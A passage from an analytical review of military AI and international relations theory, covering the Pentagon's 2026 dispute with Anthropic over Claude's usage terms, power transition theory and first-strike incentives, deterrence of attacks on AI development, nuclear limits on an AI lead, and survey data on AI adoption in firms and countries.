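In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) offer a theory of how states handle this dependence. A state wants the most expert suppliers, but it also wants to control what they develop and how others use it. Johansen and Kruck argue that it cannot maximise both, because tight control drives away expertise or makes it less useful, while expert firms left alone may neglect what the state needs or sell it to rivals.

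How a state compromises depends on two pressures. Rapid technological change makes private expertise more valuable, and strong competition with other states makes control more urgent. The combinations give four approaches, which Johansen and Kruck match to periods of American policy on autonomous weapons:

| | Moderate competition between states | Strong competition between states |
|---|---|---|
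| Moderate technological change | Build capacity together with firms (1990s) | Build capacity inside the state (mid to late 2010s) |
| Rapid technological change | Encourage firms and let them largely regulate themselves (2000s to mid-2010s) | Buy from firms under strict rules and penalties (early 2020s) |

Complaints about each approach led to the next. In the 2000s, for example, the US Army relied so heavily on Boeing to manage a programme of networked vehicles that defence officials struggled to oversee it. The army eventually cancelled the programme. In the following decade, the Pentagon tried to build more AI capacity of its own and set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, but it could not compete with private employers for skilled staff. The army had similar trouble with electricians a century earlier.

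Johansen and Kruck measure competition partly by military spending. The United States spent about 13 times as much as China in the 1990s, seven times as much in 2010 and 3.7 times as much in 2015. Their measures of technological change, patents and the computing power used to train AI models, are less convincing. They classify the mid to late 2010s as a period of moderate change, mainly because the number of AI patents stopped growing. They then cite a doubling of computing power every 3.4 months as a sign of faster progress in the early 2020s, but OpenAI had reported the same rate in 2018 for the years since 2012. If technological change was already rapid in the 2010s, their theory predicts strict rules for that period, but US policy was different.

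The theory works better as a forecast. When Johansen and Kruck published it in October 2025, they doubted that strict rules would be a stable solution. Within months, the Pentagon was publicly fighting with one of its main AI suppliers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), it was the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud until early 2026. Anthropic's terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

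The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a similar clause for every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

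On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. In early March, the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave its own departments 180 days to remove Claude.

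The Pentagon argued that a hostile supplier might disable or alter a model during a military operation. The California judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic could do so. After delivering a model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's queries, and has no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. In August 2026, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

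In September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a separate case under a different law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court held by two votes to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed that AI is unpredictable and hard to inspect. That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than other such models. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open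 in November.

The dispute fits Johansen and Kruck's theory in one respect. With technology changing fast and competition with China strong, the Pentagon imposed a strict rule with a heavy penalty, and it lost access to a supplier whose model Hegseth had praised. But their theory mostly concerns suppliers that do poor work or let technology go astray, whereas Anthropic was offering the Pentagon a model it wanted, for all but two uses. Lin's finding that the government was retaliating against a critic also points to a domestic political motive, which plays little part in the theory.

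### When the supplier sets conditions

A holder is whoever owns or operates an AI system, so this case had two: Anthropic, which owned the model, and the Pentagon, which operated its own copy. Anthropic's power over that copy was only contractual, but it had much more power over what the Pentagon could use in the future, because it could decline to supply the next model. AI improves so quickly that a copy that isn't replaced soon falls behind. By contrast, a state that bought a warship could use it for decades, even if the shipbuilder objected.

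Supporters of the government object to suppliers having any such influence. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Officials, unlike company directors, answer to voters for how a country fights. The objection is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual missions. The Pentagon said that Anthropic had proposed something close to this when it offered to consider exceptions by telephone. Anthropic denied seeking any role in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence of restrictions beyond the terms of use.

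The objection is weaker against a limit that reflects what a product can safely do. Aircraft makers also set limits on speed and load, and air forces usually accept them. Anthropic's position on lethal autonomous warfare was partly such a limit, since it was based on the model's reliability. The restriction on surveillance also involved a judgement about what the law ought to allow, which legislators normally make in a democracy. But legislators move slowly, and a company has an ordinary right not to sell its product for a use it considers harmful.

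A supplier's power depends mostly on the alternatives. While Claude was the only model in the classified cloud, a refusal could have disrupted much work. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the change was nearly complete for classified work. When there are several suppliers of similar quality, a single company can make an armed force spend time and money on a replacement, but it cannot veto what the force does.

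Even so, the delay can matter when leads are short. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best American model is worth 1.2 and the best Chinese one 1, and that both armed forces convert AI into fighting power equally well. If the United States switches to a second supplier whose model is worth 1.15, it keeps most of its advantage. But if its forces are also 10 per cent less effective while they rebuild their software and retrain their staff, their fighting power falls to about 1.04 (1.15 × 0.9), and most of the advantage disappears during that period. The Pentagon's actual changeover took about half a year, and Chinese models trail American ones by a few months.

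Ding and Dafoe's theory therefore needs to measure the armed forces' access to what industry produces, as well as industrial strength. Russia's armed forces in 1914 wanted electricity, but the country had too little industry to supply it. The United States has the strongest AI industry in the world, but its armed forces benefit only from what companies will sell and what the government will buy. Punishing a company might secure better terms from the others, but it might also discourage firms from taking military work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

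Chinese companies have less freedom to refuse the state, but Johansen and Kruck expect the Chinese government to face the same trade-off, since it too relies on expertise outside its own ministries. Ding and Dafoe cite research from 2013 that found weak links between China's military and civilian information technology sectors. If those links are still weak, Chinese forces may get less out of AI companies even if they have few disputes with them.

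## Power transition theory: growth, overtaking and the risk of war

If AI makes one state grow faster than another for long enough, it can change which of them is stronger. According to power transition theory, war between leading states is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing international order draws level with the state that leads it. A. F. K. Organski set out the theory in *World Politics* (1958). He thought that a clear leader kept the peace and that near-equality was dangerous, while many scholars at the time believed that an even balance of power kept the peace. In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1980) tested the theory against the historical record and traced major wars to differences in growth between the dominant power and its challenger.

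### Power, parity and dissatisfaction

Kugler and Tammen, in *Regional Challenge*, an essay from the early 2000s, picture world politics as a hierarchy. The dominant power and its allies make most of the rules on trade and security. Most of the great powers below are satisfied with those rules, but a dissatisfied one may fight for the leadership once it expects to overtake. The theory calculates each state's power as:

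power = population × output per head × political capacity

GDP is population times output per head. Political capacity is a government's ability to draw and use resources from its people. Researchers often estimate it by comparing the taxes a state collects with the amount expected from an economy like its own. A state with a GDP of 100 and a political capacity of 0.8 is as powerful as one with a GDP of 80 and a capacity of 1.

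Population changes slowly, output per head faster, and political capacity unpredictably. Kugler and Tammen consider a large population essential for a great power, because a small country cannot become a large one, whereas a poor country can learn to produce as much per head as a rich one. Once output per head converges, the country with more people has the larger economy. They concluded that the United States, with a quarter of China's population, could not stay dominant forever. They expected China to overtake it within 30 to 50 years, while the average Chinese person was still much poorer than the average American.

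By convention, a challenger reaches parity when it has 80 per cent of the dominant power's strength. The political scientist Jack Levy uses this threshold in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book by Steve Chan, a critic of the theory. Levy takes it from a 2000 book by Tammen and colleagues. The threshold helps researchers sort cases, but no particular event has to follow when a state crosses it.

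Parity is dangerous only if the challenger is dissatisfied. Tammen and colleagues say American GDP overtook Britain's between 1875 and 1880. They think the transition was peaceful because the United States was content with the international order Britain had built and benefited from it.

### How well the theory fits the record

Kugler and Tammen expect conflict in about half of all overtakings when the international hierarchy is well ordered. In *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War*, Lemke and Werner (1996) look beyond the great powers and treat each region as having its own hierarchy. They argue that war becomes much more likely at parity, and also when the challenger builds up its armed forces faster than the dominant power. Lemke (2002) found that parity and dissatisfaction were associated with war in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, though more strongly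 in some regions than in others.

The association is therefore fairly broad, but its cause is less clear. A state may build up its military because it wants to change the international order, or only because it expects to be attacked.

The theory's supporters also disagree about when war is most likely. Organski thought the challenger attacked before it had caught up. Organski and Kugler found that it attacked after catching up, but Tammen and colleagues later reported that the risk was highest before then. Levy points out that a challenger that attacks while it is still weaker will probably lose, so it has good reason to wait. He thinks the theory doesn't explain how the two states bargain as their power shifts.

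Dissatisfaction is even harder to establish. Researchers have tried to measure it by how closely a state's alliances resemble the leader's and by what it pays to borrow money, but no measure has won general acceptance, and many tests of the theory leave dissatisfaction out. This weakens the explanation of the Anglo-American case, because if historians infer that the Americans were satisfied from the fact that they didn't fight, the theory can't be proved wrong.

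Chan lists great-power wars that broke out without any transition and concludes that transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Levy agrees, but adds that transitions might still make war much more likely. Chan also objects to the assumption that the dominant power always defends the existing order, since he thinks the United States has often tried to change it. He worries that leaders who expect a dangerous transition will act in ways that bring one about.

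### How AI could change the sources of power

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that scholars have struggled to explain how AI affects the rivalry between the United States and China because they treat AI as a separate capability or a matter for one sector. Power transition theory starts with the demographic, economic and political sources of power, so it can be used to examine how AI changes each of them. The argument is conceptual and does not establish how large these effects are.

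The effect on population could be the most radical. If AI agents can do a person's job, a state can enlarge its workforce by adding computing power. Suppose the leader has 150 million workers and the challenger 600 million, all equally productive. The leader could match the challenger's workforce by running enough AI to do the work of another 450 million people.

The extra work done by AI would appear in the national accounts as higher output per head, so the formula for power would still hold. But Kugler and Tammen's forecast would no longer hold, because they assume that output per head converges across countries and population then decides the ranking. AI labour depends on chips and electricity, so output per head could remain unequal for as long as one country has much more of both. At present this favours the United States, which has a large lead in computing power.

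AI labour could also help China, whose population has been shrinking since 2022. (Kugler and Tammen expected higher birth rates to preserve Asia's advantage in population.) A country with many retired people and few young workers has more to gain from machines that replace workers. But factories, care homes and infantry will probably need people for longer than offices will, because AI is still weaker at physical work.

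Output per head also depends on how widely firms use AI, the subject of diffusion theory. AI could raise or lower political capacity. It could help a tax office find evasion or a ministry run its programmes with fewer staff. But a government that depends on taxing wages would lose revenue if AI replaced many workers, unless it found a way to tax the companies that gained.

AI might change a challenger's power and also make it less satisfied with the international order. Kugler and Tammen advised the United States to bring China into trade and security organisations so that it would have a stake in the existing rules. Restrictions on the sale of advanced chips may slow China's growth, but they instead give its leaders a reason to think that the American order exists to hold them back. Such a policy can therefore delay parity while making war more likely when parity comes.

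### How long an overtaking takes

The date of an overtaking depends heavily on how AI affects growth. If the challenger's output is a fraction r of the leader's and it grows faster by g a year, it draws level after ln(1/r)/g years. The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the challenger starts at 65 per cent of the leader's output and, without AI, grows two percentage points faster a year.

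| Effect of AI | Challenger's growth advantage | Years to 80 per cent | Years to equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points | 10 | 22 |
| Adds a point to the leader's growth | 1 point | 21 | 43 |
| Adds a point to the challenger's growth | 3 points | 7 | 14 |

One percentage point of growth thus moves the date of equality by 7 to 22 years. An extra point for the leader delays equality by more than an extra point for the challenger hastens it, because the gap closes very slowly when the two growth rates are similar.

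But if the theory is right, the leader's extra point would also double the time the two states spend in the dangerous range, because the challenger would take about 22 years, instead of 11, to go from 80 per cent to equality. The leader could stay out of that range altogether only if AI added at least two points to its growth, in which case the challenger would never close the gap.

If AI adds its percentage point to the leader's growth only after ten years, equality comes after about 33 years, rather than 43 if the effect is immediate. If AI raises the leader's output once, by 10 per cent, but does not change its growth rate, it delays equality by less than five years. A self-reinforcing lead of the kind Sytsma models would have a much larger effect. According to NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, transitions between great powers have usually taken decades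 or centuries.

The starting figure of 65 per cent is China's GDP relative to America's in about 2025, at market exchange rates. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy overtook the American one about a decade ago, and no war followed. By Beckley's measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, China has 11 per cent of the American score. If neither population changed, a two-point Chinese lead in GDP growth would become a four-point lead in growth on this measure, and China would draw level in about 55 years. So the dangerous period may be over, under way or two generations off, and the theory has no agreed way to choose among the measures.

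### The motive to strike first

A state that expects to fall behind a rival may prefer to fight while it is still strong. The usual explanation is a commitment problem, in which the rival cannot credibly promise restraint once it becomes the stronger state. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gave the argument its standard form in 1995.

Suppose again that two states dispute something worth 100. The leader would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 30 per cent chance later. War costs each side 10. The leader can expect 60 (70 − 10) from fighting now. If the leader waits, the challenger can expect 60 from a later war and will accept nothing less, so the leader will get at most 40.

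Both would do better than by fighting today if the challenger kept a promise to leave the leader 65 permanently. The leader would get 65 instead of the 60 it expects from war, and the challenger would get 35 instead of 20. But once the challenger was stronger, it could get 60 by fighting, so it would have a strong incentive to break the promise.

In this example, attacking now is better for the leader than waiting because the odds shift by 40 points, more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, 20. If each side's losses were 30, the leader could expect only 40 from attacking now and might get as much as 60 by waiting. Slow shifts are also less dangerous, because little changes in any one year and a state can wait to see whether the trend continues. *Commitment Problems*, a set of course notes based on the work of the economist Christopher Blattman, adds that the expected shift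 must seem almost inevitable as well as large to lead to war, and that even such a shift is not enough by itself.

With AI, the state that fears decline may be the challenger. The American Interest's *Danger Falling Powers* (2018) argues that a rising power is most dangerous when its growth peaks, because its government has promised the public greatness and sees the chance slipping away. If AI added three percentage points to the leading state's growth in the earlier calculation, the challenger would fall from 65 per cent of the leading state's output to about 53 per cent over 20 years. Under power transition theory, this would be a safer world, but the challenger's government might see its last opportunity to act.

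Kugler and Tammen thought China had good reason to be patient over Taiwan, because each year of faster growth improved its position. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would weaken their position over time, they would have less reason to wait.

Preventive wars by dominant powers are uncommon. Tammen and colleagues suggest this is because such a war would break the leader's own rules and divide its allies. Levy doubts this explanation, since allies who like the existing order have more to fear from a new leader than from a broken rule. Duan, in *Power transition in process*, offers more convincing reasons. A dominant power finds it hard to tell which rising state will become a challenger, especially if that state is accommodating while weak. Dominance can also make a state complacent. Neither reason applies to the United States today, because it identified China as its main rival years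 ago.

### Attacks on AI development

A state worried about AI could attack its rival's AI industry instead of starting a general war. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, examines this possibility in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Targets could include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, AI models, researchers and investors. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination, and states have used or considered most of these methods against nuclear programmes.

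For AI to lead to more wars, it must give leaders a reason to use force, and deterrence must also fail. Mueller concentrates on deterrence, and sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three approaches:

| Approach | Examples | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt | Hardened or duplicate data centres, concealment, strikes on the rival's means of attack | Protection is expensive and leaves weak points; strikes may start a larger war |
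| Threaten and respond | Retaliation against the attacking state | Threats to retaliate for small attacks are hard to believe; covert attackers may escape blame |
| Reassure and reward | Joint projects, openness, sharing technology | The rival may distrust the promises and use the technology |

These approaches can conflict. A country that hardens its data centres cannot also reassure its rival by leaving them exposed, and sharing technology can reduce suspicion but also make the rival more capable. Mueller therefore favours measures with few of these side effects, such as spare capacity and better ways of identifying who carried out an attack.

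He considers a large, open attack on American AI the easiest kind to deter, because the United States could retaliate severely and its industry is too big and dispersed to destroy with a few strikes. Sabotage is harder to deter because an attacker might damage a power line or corrupt a model, believing that nobody could prove who was responsible. But an operation small enough to hide will usually achieve less, and neither side can be sure that it will stay hidden or that the response will be limited.

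China may also not want to attack. It could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, copy them, and try to make better use of them. Under that strategy, spying would be more useful than sabotage. This is a plausible reading of the present contest, since Chinese companies already follow American ones closely.

Mueller, whose definition of AGI includes the ability to improve itself, did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought it would then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. AI has advanced quickly since he wrote, but the argument doesn't depend much on the date, because leaders' beliefs matter most for deterrence. If they think a rival is about to gain an unbeatable advantage, they may attack even if they are wrong. He advises the United States not to exaggerate the military value of AGI, though he recognises that AI companies have an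 interest in exaggerating it to attract investors.

Uncertainty has the same effect. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the most dangerous situation is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows how far the other has got. Faster and more open progress might therefore be safer, because both sides would know what to expect. This seems right if the rivals turn out to be roughly level, but if openness revealed that one was far ahead, it would confirm the other's fears.

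### Why nuclear weapons limit what an AI lead can buy

Fearon argues in his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House volume that AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer another. Before nuclear weapons, a state could destroy its enemy's cities only after defeating its armed forces, so having a larger economy and army mattered a great deal. A nuclear state can destroy cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population about 7 per cent the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous.

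Nuclear weapons are a serious problem for power transition theory, which measures power mainly by economic output. If GDP no longer determines whether a state can survive an attack by a larger one, overtaking in GDP matters less. AI might double a country's output without enabling it to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon argues that to escape this condition, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all the enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles and destroying them almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps, for example, and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would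 be only about 37 per cent.

The defender can also make the task harder by adding decoys, choosing routes at random, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. It could respond to a near-perfect missile defence by turning to underwater drones or smuggling small nuclear devices into the enemy's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it fears American missile defences.

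Fearon acknowledges that some imagined forms of AI would defeat all these measures, such as a system that could control the minds of enemy commanders. He regards such powers as fanciful, and thinks policy debate becomes impossible if one side can always invent another. He also identifies some limits on any AI. For example, it could not predict a random choice if it lacked the necessary information, or precisely forecast the outcome of a complex war.

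The argument is strong on conquest, but it still allows for a dangerous period in which AI improves faster than the defender can adapt. Software can change in months, while a new class of submarine takes many years. Fearon accepts that better AI could weaken existing nuclear forces for a time and set off a costly arms race. A worried government might also disperse its weapons or prepare to launch them sooner, which would make an accident more likely. Neither side could test whether a disarming strike would work, which should discourage the attacker but also makes the defender hard to reassure.

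In a conflict between nuclear powers over less than national survival, the side that cares more may win even if it has the weaker army. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. An AI lead would help the United States less over Taiwan, for example, if China cared much more about the outcome.

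AI could still help states seize territory from states without nuclear weapons, or land that a nuclear state does not consider vital. Fearon mentions Azerbaijan's use of drones in conquering Nagorno-Karabakh. But on balance he expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers must cross open ground where better sensors can find them. He thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to reorganise its arms industry, though even these would not allow it to take over a nuclear state.

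### The case for a peaceful transition

The most optimistic response to the theory is that a change of leadership no longer requires a great war. In *Understanding change in times of crises*, He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) accept that America's relative decline is probably inevitable. But they expect the contest with China to resemble a tug-of-war, with long struggles over trade, technology and international institutions, rather than a fight that one side wins outright.

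One reason is nuclear deterrence. Another is that current weapons favour defence, whereas European governments before the First World War believed that an attacker could win quickly. Many experts expected Russia to conquer Ukraine, and its failure to do so supports this second point, although the war also shows that a government can still wrongly expect a quick victory.

The group also gives smaller states a larger role than power transition theory does. Many refuse to join either side and bargain with both. In 1914, alliances helped turn a regional crisis into a general war. If fewer countries bind themselves to a great power, a local conflict has fewer ways to spread. But the United States still has extensive alliances in Europe and Asia, and the dispute over Taiwan could draw in several countries.

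History offers only partial support. He and colleagues point to the end of the Cold War, when the distribution of power changed dramatically without a great-power war. But the Soviet Union was a challenger that collapsed, so its collapse is little evidence of what happens when a challenger succeeds. America's overtaking of Britain is a closer precedent, but those two countries had much more in common than the United States and China do.

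The group accepts that proxy wars, crises and even a large war over Taiwan are possible, and warns that the trade and technology disputes are weakening the economic ties that give both sides a reason for restraint. It also accepts that one state might monopolise a decisive offensive technology, but considers this unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread fast.

As AI spreads rapidly, Fearon worries less about an AI-armed great power than about individuals and small groups who might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. He also expects AI to make propaganda more effective and deepen public distrust, which would reduce political capacity, a source of strength in power transition theory. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and he thinks Washington and Beijing could have a similar interest in limiting access to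 the most dangerous uses of AI. But AI would be harder to police than nuclear material, because the systems and laboratories that could help make a weapon are also used for valuable medical research.

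## Comparing the predictions with measured adoption of AI

The theories differ on how fast AI spreads, whether it narrows the gaps between states, and whether a state gains more by inventing AI or by using it.

| Theory | How fast AI spreads | Gaps between states | What decides who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption-capacity | Quickly where it is cheap and fits existing routines, slowly where it is expensive or disruptive | Narrow in the first case, widen in the second | Use, by armed forces that can pay and reorganise |
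| Leading-sector | Slowly to other countries, while the leader's monopoly lasts | Widen at first, then narrow as rivals copy | Invention |
| Diffusion | Over decades, with most of the gains coming late | Widen in favour of countries with many engineers, probably the United States | Use across the economy |
| General-purpose military transformation | Over decades, perhaps until the 2050s | Widen in favour of states with a strong civilian AI industry | Use, supported by civilian industry |
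| Power transition | No prediction | Depend on which state grows faster | Growth, whatever its source |

By the end of 2026, there was good evidence on how many people and firms used AI, some on how much they used it, and very little on what their countries had gained from it.

### How many American firms use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. According to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, the share that said they had used AI in the past fortnight to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, which raised the rate to about 18 per cent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the rate on this broader question rose from 17.3 per cent that month to 24.6 per cent by early October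 2026. Later figures may not be comparable. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that since 19 October the bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, a change it attributes to an executive order.

If the rate kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, half of American firms would be using AI by about autumn 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release. That is much faster than the four decades American factories took to electrify, probably because an office worker can open an AI system in a browser without any rewiring.

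The growth has also been fairly predictable. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption by the end of June matched those plans. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 per cent of firms expected to be using it six months later, and the October figure was slightly above that range.

Other measures give much higher rates, mostly because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census data from the winter of 2025–26, finds that weighting firms by number of employees raises the rate from 18 to 32 per cent, because large firms use AI more than small ones. The weighted figure is the better guide to national capability, since large firms produce more of a country's output. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of people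 surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work. Some of those users may not have told their managers. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (Malik 2025) found that about 7 per cent of firms consistently did not know whether they had used AI.

According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of all businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. That figure seems to come from the payments company Ramp, whose index stood at 55.9 per cent that month but covers only the 85,000 or so businesses in Ramp's own transaction data (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Those businesses are probably quicker than most to buy new software.

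AI use is also uneven across industries, which matters for Ding's argument about breadth. In May 2026, about 40 per cent of information businesses and 34 per cent of finance and insurance businesses used AI, but only 14 per cent of retailers did, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Over the previous six months, use had grown only among firms with at least 20 employees. Small firms may have started to catch up since then. Willison's averages for the period to early October are 23 per cent for firms with one to four employees and 41 per cent for those with 250 or more.

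### How deeply they use it

A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts advertisements with AI or the whole company relies on it. The Census Bureau asked firms about 15 business functions, from finance to research, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer.

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They reported that 69 per cent of firms used AI and that more than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The Census Bureau found a similar result for jobs. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 per cent of firms told it that AI had not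 changed their total employment in the previous six months.

Much deeper use is possible. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the gains did not come only from hiring better people.

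Anthropic had also changed how its staff worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week, so employees built tools to monitor the agents. This fits diffusion theory, in which the gains come once firms reorganise. But Anthropic is a single, unusual company, since it makes the technology, employs many experts in it and has an interest in showing that it works. A smaller share of its technical vacancies were for junior staff, which could be a problem for a theory that relies on a large supply of ordinary engineers.

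### More code, but not many more programs

Software should be among the first industries to show an economic payoff, because AI is very good at writing code and programmers took it up early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A large increase in code can lead to a much smaller increase in released programs because writing code is only part of the work. If it is a third of the work and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180 per cent, the whole job still takes about 79 per cent as long as before, so a team can release only about 27 per cent more programs. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, checking the code, fitting it to other systems and persuading people to use it. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine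 with an electric motor also saw limited gains.

Figures from the code-hosting service GitHub show a similar but milder pattern. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reports that developers uploaded code 78 per cent more often in early 2026 than a year earlier, while the number of new projects grew by 45 per cent. The number of code changes that developers accepted from AI agents each month rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million over ten months.

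The results so far therefore support diffusion theory's prediction of a delayed payoff, but only weakly, because they would look the same if much of the extra code were useless and no payoff were coming. Repeating the study would help to separate the two explanations. If the theory is right, releases and downloads should start to catch up with coding activity as firms reorganise. The theory also allows decades for the gains to arrive, so four disappointing years do little to test it, and Ding's forecast for 2030 will be a more serious test.

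### Use across countries

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who have used a generative AI product. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which adjusts data from Microsoft's own products for differences in devices and internet access. The world figure was 18.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *微软报告* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's results. Singapore reached 64.3 per cent, and the United States ranked 21st with 33.0 per cent. The United Arab Emirates leads the ranking and had passed 70 per cent by March.

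Microsoft describes a widening divide between rich and poor countries, but the size of the divide depends on how one measures it:

| | First half of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| Difference | 9.8 points | 12.6 points |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South, measured in percentage points, grew by more than a quarter. The ratio hardly changed, because use grew by about 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South. These figures don't support the idea that poor countries are catching up with rich ones, and they give little support to the idea that poor countries are falling further behind.

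Data on Claude show larger differences, perhaps because people use it mostly for work. In 2025 Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, while India used it 0.27 times as much and Nigeria 0.2 times. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 Australia led with more than six times its expected use. Within the United States, by contrast, Anthropic found that differences between states were shrinking so quickly that they might disappear in two to five years. States with more computer and mathematical professionals used Claude more. This is some of the best current support for Ding's emphasis on skills, though Claude's popularity with programmers would produce the same pattern.

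The data are weak for the comparison that matters most to these theories, between the United States and China. China was outside Microsoft's top 25 in the first quarter, so its estimated adoption rate was no higher than Italy's 30.2 per cent. But Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's limited coverage of parts of China makes the estimate uncertain. Anthropic's data do not help, because the company does not offer Claude in China.

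The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. These targets do not measure current adoption, and they concern access more than depth of use. A phone with a built-in assistant could presumably count towards them even if its owner's employer had not changed its working practices. Ding's forecast that the United States will spread AI through its economy better than China therefore remains untested.

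### How far behind Chinese models are

Most of the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. The Decoder reports a Stanford analysis in which 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories outperformed the best American open-weight model on a public leaderboard. A state without an AI industry can run such models if it has enough computing power, so how far these models lag behind the most capable ones shows how long that state has to wait for a given capability.

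Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* gives a similar lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not.

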